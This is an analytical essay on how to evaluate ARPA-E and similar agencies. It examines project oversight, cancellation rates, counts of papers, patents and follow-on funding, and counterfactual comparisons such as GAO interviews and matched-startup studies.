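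ARPA-E routinely changed its projects. The National Academies found that the agency increased project budgets by an average of $0.2 million, on awards averaging $2.3 million, and extended projects by an average of half a year. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. For 17 percent of projects, this happened about once a year or more often. The true figures are higher because some edits are missing from the database.

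Managers rated each project every quarter as green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (having missed a major milestone and perhaps unable to recover). Of these ratings, 55 percent were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. Sixty-one percent of projects never received a red rating.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that managers changed timelines more than anything else and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budgets or timelines managers had cut were less likely to produce early outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. The researchers concluded that active management lets an agency take large risks at the start and limit its losses later. This is plausible, but the cuts themselves may have reduced output by disrupting the work or ending it before a team could publish, and the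 comparison cannot show how much these projects would have produced without the cuts.

### Stopping a project

ARPA-E ended few projects early. The National Academies calculated a cancellation rate of 5 percent, from 25 cancellations among the 484 projects funded by August 2016. But 249 of those projects were still running and could be cancelled later. Among the 235 that had ended, the rate was 11 percent. This figure is probably too high, because cancelled projects end sooner than others and so are overrepresented among a young agency's finished projects. The eventual rate is most likely between the two.

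Missed milestones were the most common reason for cancellation, and all but three of the terminated projects ended with a red rating. But 34 percent of the time, a project rated red moved up to yellow or green the next quarter. The committee used this to argue against an automatic rule such as ending any project after two red quarters, since a team might have fallen behind only because its leader was ill. Because the same manager gives the ratings and recommends the cancellation, a close match between them shows that managers are consistent, but not that their decisions are right.

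The committee's example of a cancelled project was General Electric's attempt to make smaller magnetic components for power converters. General Electric had to do unexpected work to get a deposition reactor running, and solving the technical problems would have cost about twice as much as planned. ARPA-E and the company agreed to stop three months early, before spending the full $811,520. The committee thought the project might have gone better with more time and if ARPA-E's team, whose expertise was in electrical engineering, had included materials scientists. An evaluator who only counted cancellations would see this one as a sign of firm management, but it saved at most three months and may partly reflect a gap in the agency's expertise.

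SWITCHES, the one program that the committee studied as a whole, funded 14 projects on transistors for high-power electrical equipment. ARPA-E cancelled two of them within two years, which the committee praised as "a robust and active oversight policy". But two cancellations out of 14 are weak evidence of active oversight. If every ARPA-E project were equally likely to be cancelled, at the agency's overall rate of 5.7 percent (25 out of 440 as of September 2015), a program of 14 would lose two or more about 19 percent of the time by chance.

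The committee's other observations about SWITCHES are more informative. It approved of the mix of materials and devices but noted that almost none of the major manufacturers were taking part, so there was no obvious company to adopt a successful technology. It also said that one project, at HRL Laboratories, had not been selected rigorously enough. Two of HRL's partner companies had little experience in the field. ARPA-E quickly had them removed, so the manager did correct the mistake, though more careful selection might have avoided it.

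### Reporting and changes of manager

Close management takes up researchers' time. The HRL investigator was satisfied with the site visits but disappointed by the quarterly paperwork, and a Harvard investigator told the National Academies that simpler reports and fewer meetings would have left more time for research. Other teams valued the pressure. The founder of Foro Energy, a laser-drilling company, called the quarterly technical check-in "a big forcing function". Chiang thought the expectation of results mattered more than the particular milestones. An evaluator could ask teams to separately record the hours they spend on reports and on technical discussions, since their complaints were mostly about paperwork.

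The HRL investigator also worried that a new program manager might lose interest in the project, which ARPA-E had selected partly because an earlier manager was interested in gallium nitride. Foro, however, described the handovers among its three managers as seamless. The National Academies found that 70 percent of ARPA-E projects had at least one change of manager, and that these projects were no more likely than others to end early or finish with a red rating.

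Projects that changed managers were more likely to file a patent application. The committee suggested that handovers might be beneficial, but project extensions offer a simpler explanation. An extended project has more time to file a patent application and more time to outlast its manager, so handovers and patent filings could be correlated even if the new managers contributed nothing. The analysis did not account for this because it adjusted for each project's initial length, not its final length.

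A project can also lose its strongest advocate without any change in its rating. An evaluator could check for this by comparing how often managers visit, extend or add money to projects they chose with how often they do so for projects they inherited.

### Warning signs and how they mislead

An agency that never cancels a project may have managers who can't admit mistakes, lawyers who won't let them cancel, or, if it is young, too few projects to judge by. At ARPA-E's cancellation rate of 5.7 percent, an agency with 20 projects would have about a 31 percent chance of no cancellations, and one with 50 projects about a 5 percent chance. Managers can also stop weak work without a formal cancellation, by refusing an extension or removing a partner. A high cancellation rate is ambiguous too, because careless selection gives managers more projects to cancel.

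If a manager's choices closely track the review scores, the manager may have little real freedom to overrule reviewers. The reviewers may also have been good, or the manager may have recruited reviewers who thought alike. In a program with nine awards, one different choice would change the share of awards going to promoted proposals by 11 percentage points, so the evaluator should look across several programs before drawing conclusions. Frequent departures from the scores are not necessarily a good sign, because favoritism would also produce them. ARPA-E hands a proposal to another manager when there is a conflict of interest, and an evaluator should check that this happens. Managers could also record, at the time of selection, why each promoted proposal deserved the money more than the higher-scoring one it displaced.

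Milestones that never change suggest that managers are not steering, unless the database does not record all edits. When milestones do change, the evaluator should check whether they become easier or harder. ARPA-E's staff said they sometimes raised targets for teams that were doing well. If an agency only lowers targets, its green ratings are weak evidence of progress.

Reviewers can overlook a poor choice of project when its program manager steered it responsively. Ceres, a plant biotechnology company, received about $5 million from ARPA-E to develop grasses for biofuel that needed less fertilizer. When the biofuel market changed, its program manager worked aggressively to revise the project's goals, as program managers are meant to do under the ARPA model. But the National Academies concluded that the money had done little to change the company's path and that another Energy Department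 program was already funding very similar work.

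## Counting early outputs

A well-managed project can still change little, as Ceres showed, so an evaluator also has to look at what the projects have produced. Within five years, these outputs are usually papers, patents, follow-on funding, new companies and new groups of researchers working together. All of these measures favor some kinds of team over others, so an agency can improve its totals just by changing whom it funds.

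### Papers and patents

Papers are usually the first outputs to appear. A published paper is evidence that a team learned something other scientists considered new. Counting papers favors universities, where careers depend on publishing. Start-ups publish mainly to convince investors that a technology works, and established companies have little reason to publish. Teams can raise the count by splitting one result into several papers or thanking the agency in papers it barely supported.

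A paper's influence appears slowly. The National Academies pointed to research showing that citations to a paper peak years after publication and that the median lag before a patent cites it is nearly a decade.

The total also depends on who is counting. By mid-2015, 581 articles and 74 patents had acknowledged ARPA-E's support. The agency's own totals, apparently published in early 2016, were 1,104 papers and 101 patents. Its paper count probably included papers that teams reported to the agency without acknowledging it in print, because teams are unlikely to have almost doubled their papers in under a year while their patents rose by about a third.

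A patent shows that an examiner accepted an invention as new and that its owner thought it worth protecting, but not that anyone will use it. Anna Goldstein, who analyzed ARPA-E's outputs for the 2017 committee, told Federal News Network that she used patents as a proxy because lower costs and new products don't appear right away. Patent counts, like paper counts, are easy to inflate, since a team can split one invention across several applications.

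Established companies do badly on all these measures. At ARPA-E, they produced fewer papers and patents than other teams and attracted less follow-on funding. The National Academies doubted that this meant their projects had failed. Such companies can rely on trade secrets, may not patent technologies they don't plan to sell, and can pay for commercialization themselves. An agency could improve its numbers by no longer funding them, but it might then lack companies able to put its technologies to use. This was already a risk in the SWITCHES program.

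Patents are also slow to appear. ARPA-E projects took an average of four years to produce one, according to the National Academies. The true average is probably longer, because the oldest projects were only about six years old and the calculation could not include patents that took longer. Later totals show how much this delay matters. The figures below come from ARPA-E's early count, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, an ARPA-E fact sheet (2024) and a flyer from the Association of American Universities, AAU (2026). The last column gives dollars per patent.

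| Count | Money awarded | Patents | Money per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E, early count | $1.3 billion | 101 | $12.9 million |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | $2 billion | 346 | $5.8 million |
| ARPA-E, January 2024 | $3.68 billion | 1,073 | $3.4 million |
| AAU, March 2026 | $4.21 billion | 1,240 | $3.4 million |

Much of the almost fourfold increase in ARPA-E's patent figure probably came from older projects whose patents had finally been issued. Comparing a five-year-old agency with ARPA-E's current figure would therefore make the young agency look far worse than it was. A fair comparison would use ARPA-E's figure from when it was the same age.

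### ARPA-E and two neighboring offices

Goldstein compared ARPA-E with the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds basic research, and its Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work, over the same years. According to the National Academies' *Consultants' Reports of Data Analysis*, she used publicly available data, so an outsider could repeat her analysis without the agency's cooperation. She excluded projects led by national laboratories and linked each remaining award to the papers and patents credited to it.

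| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

These are raw figures, and the offices make different kinds of awards, so Goldstein controlled for award size, project length, recipient type and fiscal year. ARPA-E's publishing lead over the Office of Science then disappeared. ARPA-E's awards were larger and ran slightly longer, which had given its teams more opportunity to publish. Its publishing lead over EERE remained after the controls, and it also patented more than either office.

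She also checked the quality of the papers and patents. ARPA-E's papers appeared in leading energy journals more often than EERE's did, and they received about as many citations as the Office of Science's papers. Its patents contained more claims than those of either office and were more likely than EERE's to be cited by later patents. ARPA-E's teams were therefore not just filing many trivial patents.

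The cost per patent is less reliable because it is a simple ratio with no controls. A larger share of EERE's awards led to a patent, but the Office of Science spent less per patent, so which office looks better at producing patents depends on the measure. The two measures could differ in this way if EERE's awards were much larger.

The National Academies took the comparison with EERE as support for ARPA-E's "value proposition", but this goes too far because the offices have different missions, as the committee itself cautioned. A project that demonstrates a nearly finished technology can succeed without a paper or a patent. The controls also cannot separate the effect of ARPA-E's support from differences in the teams it funded, since it may have attracted teams that were about to patent something anyway. Comparisons with similar start-ups and rejected applicants handle this selection problem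 better.

ARPA-E's teams published as often as Office of Science teams with similar awards, which adds to the evidence that program managers did not use their freedom to fund weak science.

### How often chance hides a difference

Goldstein's comparison covered whole agencies, but an evaluator often has to judge one program, where the counts are much smaller. At ARPA-E's rate of one patent per $8.2 million, a $50 million program would produce about 6.1 patents on average. At EERE's rate of one per $28.4 million, it would produce about 1.8.

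If patents arrive independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of seeing exactly k patents when the expected number is λ is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. This gives:

| Patents observed | Chance at ARPA-E's rate | Chance at EERE's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 to 3 | 14% | 73% |
| 4 to 6 | 45% | 10% |
| 7 or more | 41% | 0.2% |

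Suppose the evaluator treats four or more patents as a sign of a program like ARPA-E's. By chance, about 14 percent of programs with ARPA-E's patent rate would fall short, and about 10 percent of programs with EERE's rate would pass. If the evaluator compared one program of each kind, the one with EERE's rate would have at least as many patents as the other about 8 percent of the time. A program with the Office of Science's rate, which implies an average of 2.8 patents, would match or beat the ARPA-E-like program 17 percent of the time.

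These error rates are too low because patents cluster within projects. ARPA-E's average award was about $2.3 million, which at $8.2 million per patent implies 0.28 patents per award. If patents were spread at random, about 24 percent of awards would have at least one (1 − e^(−0.28)). The actual share was 13 percent, so the projects with patents must have averaged about two each. If patents always came in pairs, a $50 million program would produce an average of three pairs at ARPA-E's rate and 0.9 at EERE's. The weaker program would then match or beat the stronger one's patent count about 20 percent of the time.

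If a program is so young that it has only half as many patents as these rates imply, and the patents still come in pairs, the figure rises to about 36 percent, and an evaluator would do little better than guess.

Pooling programs makes comparisons of patent counts much more reliable. With four such programs on each side, $200 million in all, and the full rates, the weaker group would match or exceed the stronger group's count less than 2 percent of the time, even if patents came in pairs. Patent counts are therefore more useful for judging an agency than for ranking its program managers.

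Ranking managers by early outputs would also be unfair because fields differ in how often projects produce patents and papers. By 2017, 60 percent of the projects in the BEEST battery program had produced a patent, while most ARPA-E programs had produced none. More than 80 percent of projects in the carbon-capture program had led to a paper. A manager working on batteries could look more productive than an equally good manager in another field.

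A single prolific team can also distort an average. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, summarized later work on the same comparison and reported averages of 0.52 patents and 2.42 papers per ARPA-E project (ITIF 2018). In a program of 15 projects, one university laboratory with 30 papers would raise the average by two papers even if the other 14 teams published nothing. The share of projects with at least one output is harder to distort, but it doesn't count any outputs after a team's first.

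### Follow-on funding and new companies

Follow-on funding can arrive quickly, sometimes before a project ends. But counting it favors start-ups, which must raise outside money to survive. They accounted for 64 percent of the ARPA-E awards that attracted private follow-on funding. The count may miss a large company that spends its own money on the next prototype.

The measure can also be defined broadly. ARPA-E (2023) counted any commercial funding "committed or received" after an award took effect, whether for the funded project or for work "directly or indirectly related" to it. Under that definition, an agency that paid for one component could count an investment in the whole company.

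The solar company 1366 Technologies shows how hard it is to credit an agency for follow-on funding. It already had venture capital and was in the middle of a funding round when it applied to ARPA-E. The agency gave it $4 million between 2010 and 2012, and the company went on to raise more than $50 million. The National Academies credited ARPA-E with letting the team investigate the basic science behind a better manufacturing process, so the award may well have mattered. But an agency could report a large amount of follow-on funding just by choosing companies that investors were about to back.

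The 2017 study gives two figures for the share of projects with follow-on funding, a quarter in one passage and 9.5 percent in another. The lower figure almost certainly covers private money alone, because ARPA-E (2016) reported that 45 projects had attracted private follow-on funding, and 45 out of 475 is 9.5 percent. The higher figure probably includes public money as well. ARPA-E also reported that 60 projects had partnered with other government agencies. If none of those were among the 45, the combined share would be 105 out of 475, or 22 percent. This is still slightly below a quarter, so the two passages may also have used different sets of projects.

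The electricity storage projects in the same study show a similar gap:

| Definition of follow-on funding | All ARPA-E projects | Storage projects |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | 45 of 475 (9.5%) | about 12 of 63 (19%) |
| Public or private | about 25% | 20 of 63 (32%) |

Storage projects were twice as successful as the agency's projects overall on the narrower definition, and the gap is smaller on the broader one. Comparing the 32 percent for storage with the 9.5 percent for the whole agency makes storage look more than three times as successful, because the two figures use different definitions.

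Advocates usually quote the total private funding in dollars. Hart and Kearney (2017), in *ARPA-E*, argued for a larger budget partly because 580 teams had received about $1.5 billion from the agency and raised more than $1.8 billion from private sources. AAU put the private total at nearly $15.2 billion in March 2026. That September, C3 Solutions' *ARPA-E* (2026), a paper from a conservative energy-policy group, put it at nearly $20 billion, more than four times what ARPA-E had spent.

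That ratio is a poor guide to a typical project. All of the $20 billion went to 293 of more than 1,750 projects, or about 17 percent. The total rose by almost a third between the two reports, while the number of new companies rose only from 173 to 181. Unless the two groups counted differently, a few large deals probably account for most of the increase. An evaluator should ask for the median and the total without the five largest deals.

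Counts of new companies favor universities over existing start-ups, which have already been founded. All 20 of the new companies in Goldstein's data grew out of university projects. A company can form quickly; Harvard's project on slippery coatings, for example, began in April 2013 and had led to a start-up with $3 million in venture capital by October 2014. But registering a company costs very little, so an agency that wanted a higher count could encourage every professor it funds to start one. Counting only companies that still have staff or customers after two years would exclude most of the empty ones, but would delay the count by two years.

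### New research communities

ARPA-style agencies also hope to bring together researchers who would not otherwise meet. One ARPA-E program, FOCUS, paired solar cell specialists with engineers who use concentrated sunlight for heat. Howard Branz, one of its program directors, told the 2017 committee that these groups had been "totally separate". AMPED, a battery management program, drew on acoustic monitoring methods that geologists use.

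The National Academies committee originally planned to check whether ARPA-E's funding raised the proportion of people working together for the first time, using the names on proposals and wider networks of co-authors. But the committee decided that it was too early to tell whether lasting communities would form, and suggested this comparison for future studies.

Joint papers would be better evidence of collaboration than joint proposals. ARPA-E encourages interdisciplinary teams, so applicants have a reason to add an unfamiliar partner whether or not they intend to work together. The most convincing evidence would be partners continuing to collaborate after the funding ends. When projects last three years, few teams will have had time to show this by an agency's fifth year.

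Counts of outputs cannot capture any of this, because they treat each project as separate. Price, Ho and colleagues (2026) argued in *People, Places & Things* that this is the wrong way to study programs whose managers deliberately assemble people and institutions. They used the impact sheets that ARPA-E published between 2010 and 2020, which cover 61 projects in 23 programs, to map the links among researchers, organizations, funders, papers and patents.

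The paper reports 78 links between projects through 32 shared entities, mostly universities and national laboratories. Twenty of the 23 programs shared at least one person or organization with another program. The overlap came mainly from organizations, 19 percent of which took part in more than one program, compared with 1.4 percent of researchers.

These links are weak evidence that ARPA-E created communities. Two projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology count as linked even if their teams have never spoken, and Price and colleagues note that a shared institution does not prove communication. The agency's impact sheets also overrepresent successful projects. The study did not compare ARPA-E with other funders, whose projects might be just as connected through the same large universities.

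The study is more useful as a reminder that an agency's projects are not independent of one another. Suppose an agency has ten programs of 14 projects each, and results within a program have a correlation of just 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of projects by 1 + (14 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.3. The 140 projects then provide only as much information as about 61 independent ones would.

Price and colleagues recommended that agencies record a permanent identifier for every funded person and organization from the start, and update the list as projects gain partners and funders. This would take a new agency very little effort and would let an evaluator measure these overlaps directly.

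### Reading a portfolio by hand

Some questions require a person to review individual projects. The 2017 committee did this for all 63 electricity storage projects that ARPA-E had funded through June 2015. Storage was the agency's largest class of technology. Five of the projects had been cancelled, 28 were complete and 30 were still running. They came from three focused programs and two open calls. A typical project lasted 2.7 years and cost about $980,000 a year.

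The committee first sorted the 63 projects by what they were trying to do. Thirty-six aimed to prove a concept and 27 to build a prototype. None tried to scale up production, as one would expect of an agency meant to fund early-stage work. Twenty-five projects were for stationary storage, 21 for vehicles and 17 for both. In 47 projects, either a small company was developing its founder's own technology or a professor was pursuing a new idea. Sorting projects this way lets an evaluator check an agency's description of itself against what it funded.

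The committee then looked for earlier work on each idea and found significant prior work in public sources for 50 of the 63 projects, though in 25 of those cases the lead researcher's own institution had done it. About half of the 63 projects showed clear evidence of addressing white space. Only 13 lacked significant prior work, so at least about 18 of the white-space projects must have built on something already known, which is possible because a known idea can still lack adequate funding.

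The committee judged that much of the portfolio carried medium or high technical risk, that the projects generally overlapped little with work others funded, and that most of the program directors had suitable technical backgrounds. These are expert opinions, and other experts might have judged differently. Two people could rate each project separately, without knowing how it turned out, and publish how often they agreed.

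The committee turned to the counts only after this. The 63 projects had produced 115 papers and 22 patents by January 2016. At the typical budget and length, they would have cost about $167 million. That much funding would yield about 20 patents at ARPA-E's average rate and six at EERE's. Unlike a single $50 million program, this portfolio is large enough that luck is very unlikely to explain the difference from EERE's rate.

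The National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E's projects found that four companies had a mass-produced storage product on the market by the end of 2016, but it could not be sure that ARPA-E had supported those products. Most of the companies with products had existed before their awards and already had a clear technical plan. ARPA-E had typically paid for a demonstration or an improvement. According to the committee, such projects made up most of what the agency counted as successes, because a new concept takes seven to ten years to mature.

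Counting early successes would reward an agency for funding companies that were already close to succeeding, but an evaluator who read the project files would notice this. The committee asked ARPA-E for the final reports of all completed projects as well as lists of papers and patents, and a later evaluator should do the same. Final reports may also explain why an approach failed. Such explanations are seldom published, and they can save other researchers from repeating the approach.

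White space, meaning a gap left by other funders, is one of the few tests available in an agency's first year, since it depends on what those funders were doing when the agency chose a project. But a field may be empty because the idea is bad, and a project can fill a gap without transforming an industry. The National Academies gave the example of GRID DATA, a program that built open models and datasets of the electricity system. It met a need that others had overlooked but was not itself likely to be transformational. The committee also warned against requiring ARPA-E to be the only federal funder of a technology.

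The second National Academies evaluation, published in 2026, added a measure of "field crowding", which C3 Solutions describes as how far later patents clustered around the technologies that awardees had worked on. About 40 percent of awards showed a significant increase, and just over half showed no significant change. Grist attributed the increase to other companies joining in once a start-up had proved that a technology was feasible. This is possible, but good program managers also look for fields that are about to take off, and such fields would have become crowded anyway. The measure also requires years of later patents, so it would be of little use at year five.

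### Whether the counts measure the right thing

Arati Prabhakar warned the National Academies committee that an agency seeking transformational innovation has no viable metrics of success, and her warning applies to everything in this list. The committee did not really dispute it, but replied that federal spending on energy technology receives more scrutiny than defense spending, so any technical evaluation of ARPA-E had to rely on metrics to some extent. It accepted that all metrics are imperfect, used several together and insisted that no single one suited every project.

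ARPA-E needed metrics, but that does not show that they predict transformation. Several imperfect measures are better than one only if they are wrong in different ways. Patents, private investment and new companies all favor technologies that are close to market, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. An agency with twice as many patents as another is not necessarily twice as good, so these measures work best as a minimum standard, which is how the committee's consultants used them.

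Another criticism is that the usual measures don't capture what the public is paying for. Supporters justified ARPA-E as a way to strengthen the economy, protect the environment and improve national security, but evaluators have mostly judged it by its scientific and commercial results and its internal organization. According to this criticism, good scores can also distract from what the agency lacks, such as a built-in military customer like DARPA's and enough money to finish developing a technology.

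The criticism is largely right about what the counts contain. Patents on a better oil drill and a better battery each add one to the total, whatever their effect on emissions. The 2017 committee wanted measures of social, economic and environmental impact but concluded there was too little evidence so soon.

An evaluator can still connect early outputs to public purposes. The 2017 committee wanted project records linked to program goals and, through those goals, to the agency's mission. A storage program, for example, might record at the start the price at which batteries would displace gas-fired power plants, then report how far each prototype is from that price. GRIDS, the grid storage program, already had a suitable target of less than $100 per kilowatt-hour. An evaluator would learn more about future emissions from how close a prototype came to that target than from how many patents its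 team had filed.

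## Comparing funded work with what would have happened anyway

If a funded storage prototype comes close to its target price, the agency deserves credit only for the progress that would not have happened anyway. To estimate that progress, an evaluator has to find people or projects that show what happens without the award. The table lists five ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What the evaluator assumes | Data needed |
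|---|---|---|
| Ask applicants what they would have done | They know, and they answer honestly | Interviews or application forms |
| Track rejected applicants | They were as promising as the winners | Their names, later funding and later results |
| Match funded teams with similar outsiders | The data include every trait that affects both selection and success | Traits of both groups before the award, and results measured the same way |
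| Compare applicants just above and below a funding cutoff | Those near the line are almost equally good, and nobody moved the line for a favorite | The full ranking, the number of awards, and results on both sides |
| Draw lots among near-equal proposals | The draw was honest, and losers are as easy to follow as winners | A list of entrants, the draw and later results |

### Asking applicants and following those who lost

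An agency can easily ask applicants, starting with its first call for proposals, what they would do without its funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took this approach when two House chairmen wanted to know whether private investors would have paid for ARPA-E's projects. GAO staff interviewed 13 award winners for *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Could Benefit from Information on Applicants' Prior Funding* (2012). Ten said that without ARPA-E they would have dropped the project or needed at least ten years to develop a product, though winners have an obvious interest in giving that answer.

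The application forms also gave little evidence of whether private investors would have funded the work. In its third funding round, ARPA-E began asking small companies why private investors would not support their projects. GAO read the answers of four winners that already had private backers. Two described how the award would extend their existing work but not why investors had refused to fund the extension, and one wrote only that the research was too risky. The fourth attached a letter from its investors explaining which parts of the research they would fund and which they would not. GAO recommended that ARPA-E consider requiring such letters and checking applicants' answers against venture capital databases. A letter is better evidence than an applicant's own explanation, although investors also gain when the government pays for the riskiest part of a company's research.

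GAO's most useful evidence came from 33 applicants who had met ARPA-E's criteria and whom officials said they would have funded if they had had more money. They are a much better comparison group for the winners than rejected applicants in general. GAO interviewed 22 of them, and 18 had looked for money elsewhere. Two had obtained venture capital for very similar work, and four had obtained public or nonprofit money, but only after shifting their proposals toward basic science. GAO concluded that private investors alone could not have funded most ARPA-E projects.

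This conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are small and GAO collected them early, in September 2011, only 14 to 17 months after ARPA-E announced the winners of those rounds. Two successes out of 22 is 9 percent, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 29 percent. Only five of the 22 had approached private investors. If the two successes were among those five, as seems likely, 40 percent of those who tried had succeeded.

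Republican staff on the House science committee read GAO's working papers differently. GAO had found that 18 of ARPA-E's first 121 winners had private investment before their awards. According to the House Science Committee (2012), 12 of the 18 planned to use ARPA-E's money to advance or accelerate work that others had already funded. One winner wrote that the award, together with another $1 million in venture financing, would bring its schedule forward from late 2012 or early 2013 to 2011. This gives an unusually precise estimate of additionality for one company, a gain of one to two years, though it does not show that the award was wasted.

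Evaluators who follow rejected applicants need to follow all of them, including those who never apply again. The Research on Research Institute analyzed more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs. Its *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that researchers who narrowly missed an early grant and later reapplied had higher citation rates than those who had narrowly won one. This was probably because researchers whose work went well without the grant were more likely to reapply, not because rejection improved their work. Those who didn't reapply disappeared from the funders' records.

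### Matching ARPA-E's first startups

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, compared ARPA-E's earliest startups with several kinds of similar company. Their data cover 1,287 US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, in four groups:

- 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010
- startups that ARPA-E rejected that year but publicly "encouraged"
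- startups funded that year by EERE, the Energy Department's renewable energy office
- all other clean-technology startups

ARPA-E's 25 companies differed from the rejected companies at the start. Of ARPA-E's companies, 56 percent already had venture capital and 56 percent had filed a patent, compared with 18 and 38 percent of the rejected companies. Energy storage was the focus of 36 percent of ARPA-E's companies, compared with 6 percent of startups overall.

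The researchers first used regressions to adjust for each company's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture funding. They then repeated the analysis on a sample built by coarsened exact matching, which compares companies only if they share a technology sector and age band and match on whether they had earlier patents and whether they had earlier venture funding. For example, it would compare a battery startup founded in 2008 that had a patent but no venture funding only with battery startups of similar age that also had a patent but no venture funding. The matched sample contained 238 companies, including 23 of ARPA-E's 25.

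The table compares ARPA-E's companies with other clean-technology startups in the matched sample. The ratios and the last two intervals are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Result after the award | ARPA-E startups relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | 2.2 times as many | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | 1.9 times as much | 0.7 to 5.1 |
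| Odds of acquisition or stock-market listing | 0.7 times | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Odds of surviving through 2019 | 1.4 times | 0.4 to 4.8 |

Only the patent result is statistically significant. The researchers' heading for the business results, "ARPA-E startups were no more successful than similar firms", is stronger than their evidence supports. The interval for venture capital runs from 30 percent less money to five times as much. If ARPA-E had doubled the money its companies raised, the study would have had only about a 28 percent chance of finding a significant result, and the effect would have had to be roughly fourfold for that chance to reach 80 percent. EERE's startups raised about 1.8 times as much as other startups, and that difference was significant. ARPA-E's estimate was slightly higher but was not significant because it was less precise.

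The interval is also compatible with no effect. In the full sample of 1,287 companies, the estimate for ARPA-E was only 1.05 times as much venture capital, so the result depends heavily on which companies the researchers include. Goldstein and colleagues called the finding tentative and hoped others would repeat the analysis with more companies.

The estimated benefit of funding depends even more on the comparison group. The applicants ARPA-E rejected raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as other startups in the matched sample. On those estimates, the companies it funded raised about 18 times as much as the ones it rejected. An agency could truthfully publish that figure even though nobody had detected any advantage over ordinary startups.

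The rejected companies may have been an unusually weak group. They came from an opt-in public list that covered only 18 percent of the 565 applications ARPA-E rejected. ARPA-E published the list to help applicants make connections, so a company that had already found an investor had less reason to join. Goldstein and colleagues offered another explanation, that ARPA-E attracted companies with riskier or more expensive plans and its awards helped the winners catch up with everyone else.

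### Selection and the missing spinouts

The patent result is more reliable, but it does not show that ARPA-E caused the extra patents. Before the researchers adjusted for earlier patents and venture funding, ARPA-E's startups appeared to file about four times as many patents as other startups. The adjustment cut this to about twice as many. Since adjusting for two easily observed traits halved the ratio, adjusting for traits missing from the data might reduce it further. For example, a program director who reads the proposal and questions the team could notice promise that the data don't capture.

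Comparisons with the other groups rule out some explanations. Rejected applicants patented no more than other startups, so ARPA-E's applicants were not an unusually inventive group. EERE's startups had no advantage either, which suggests that federal money alone did not produce the patents. But ARPA-E could have picked the most inventive applicants. Its staff could also have raised the count just by encouraging companies to patent, because the agency celebrates patents. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and concluded that they could not separate selection from treatment without random assignment.

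Less careful comparisons are even more exposed to this problem. Hart and Kearney had argued for ARPA-E by pointing out that its companies raised more private capital than other clean-energy startups. Goldstein and colleagues also found that 52 percent of ARPA-E's startups raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40 percent of other startups, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for what the companies looked like before the award.

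According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020), an ARPA-E spokesperson had a different objection, that the study left out startups that grew out of university projects. The most prominent was QuantumScape, a Stanford battery company about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, the former ARPA-E program director, said he had also found $230 million in venture capital that the study had missed. Adding that sum and the money raised by QuantumScape and four other spinouts would have nearly doubled the study's total of $984 million. Goldstein replied that her team had included only companies that existed at the time of the award, to compare "apples to apples".

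The spinouts matter for judging ARPA-E as a whole because they may include some of its most valuable results. But adding them only to ARPA-E's side would have biased the comparison. A fair comparison would also include spinouts from university projects that ARPA-E rejected or EERE funded. The missing $230 million raises the same problem, because an equally careful search might have found missing deals for the other 1,262 companies. Danielson was also not a neutral critic, since his investment firm, Breakthrough Energy Ventures, had backed ten ARPA-E startups, including QuantumScape.

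### Following people for longer

Matching is more convincing when evaluators can see how both groups performed for years before the award. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this approach to study the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit that funds biomedical scientists. HHMI usually supported scientists for at least five years, let them change projects freely and was lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasted three to five years, paid for defined projects and were harder to renew after a failure.

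The researchers had no data on HHMI's runners-up, so they compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on other grants, mainly from NIH. They estimated each scientist's probability, p, of an HHMI appointment from traits such as career age, funding and highly cited papers. They then weighted each prizewinner in proportion to p/(1 − p), so one with a 50 percent chance of appointment would count nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

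On this comparison, HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39 percent more papers and 97 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. The flops are hard to explain if HHMI merely picked rising stars, but they fit the idea that its scientists took more risks. However, HHMI also gave its scientists more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Its selection committee may also have recognized people who were about to try something new.

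The result doesn't transfer directly to ARPA-style agencies, which give researchers technical milestones and can stop their projects. Its timing is more relevant to them. The two groups' output stayed close for three years and diverged only after four to five, so an evaluator who made the same comparison in year three would have found no benefit.

A change in what scientists study may be visible before the outcomes of their research are. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers of scientists funded by the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation with those of matched scientists. After a grant, the funded scientists' papers moved closer to the grant's topic, and the shift was largest for ARPA-E. This supports ARPA-E's claim that it draws new people into energy research. But some of the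 shift is almost automatic, because people paid to work on a topic usually publish on it. Scientists who apply to ARPA-E may also already be changing direction. An evaluator could learn more by checking whether the funded scientists stay in the field after the money ends.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

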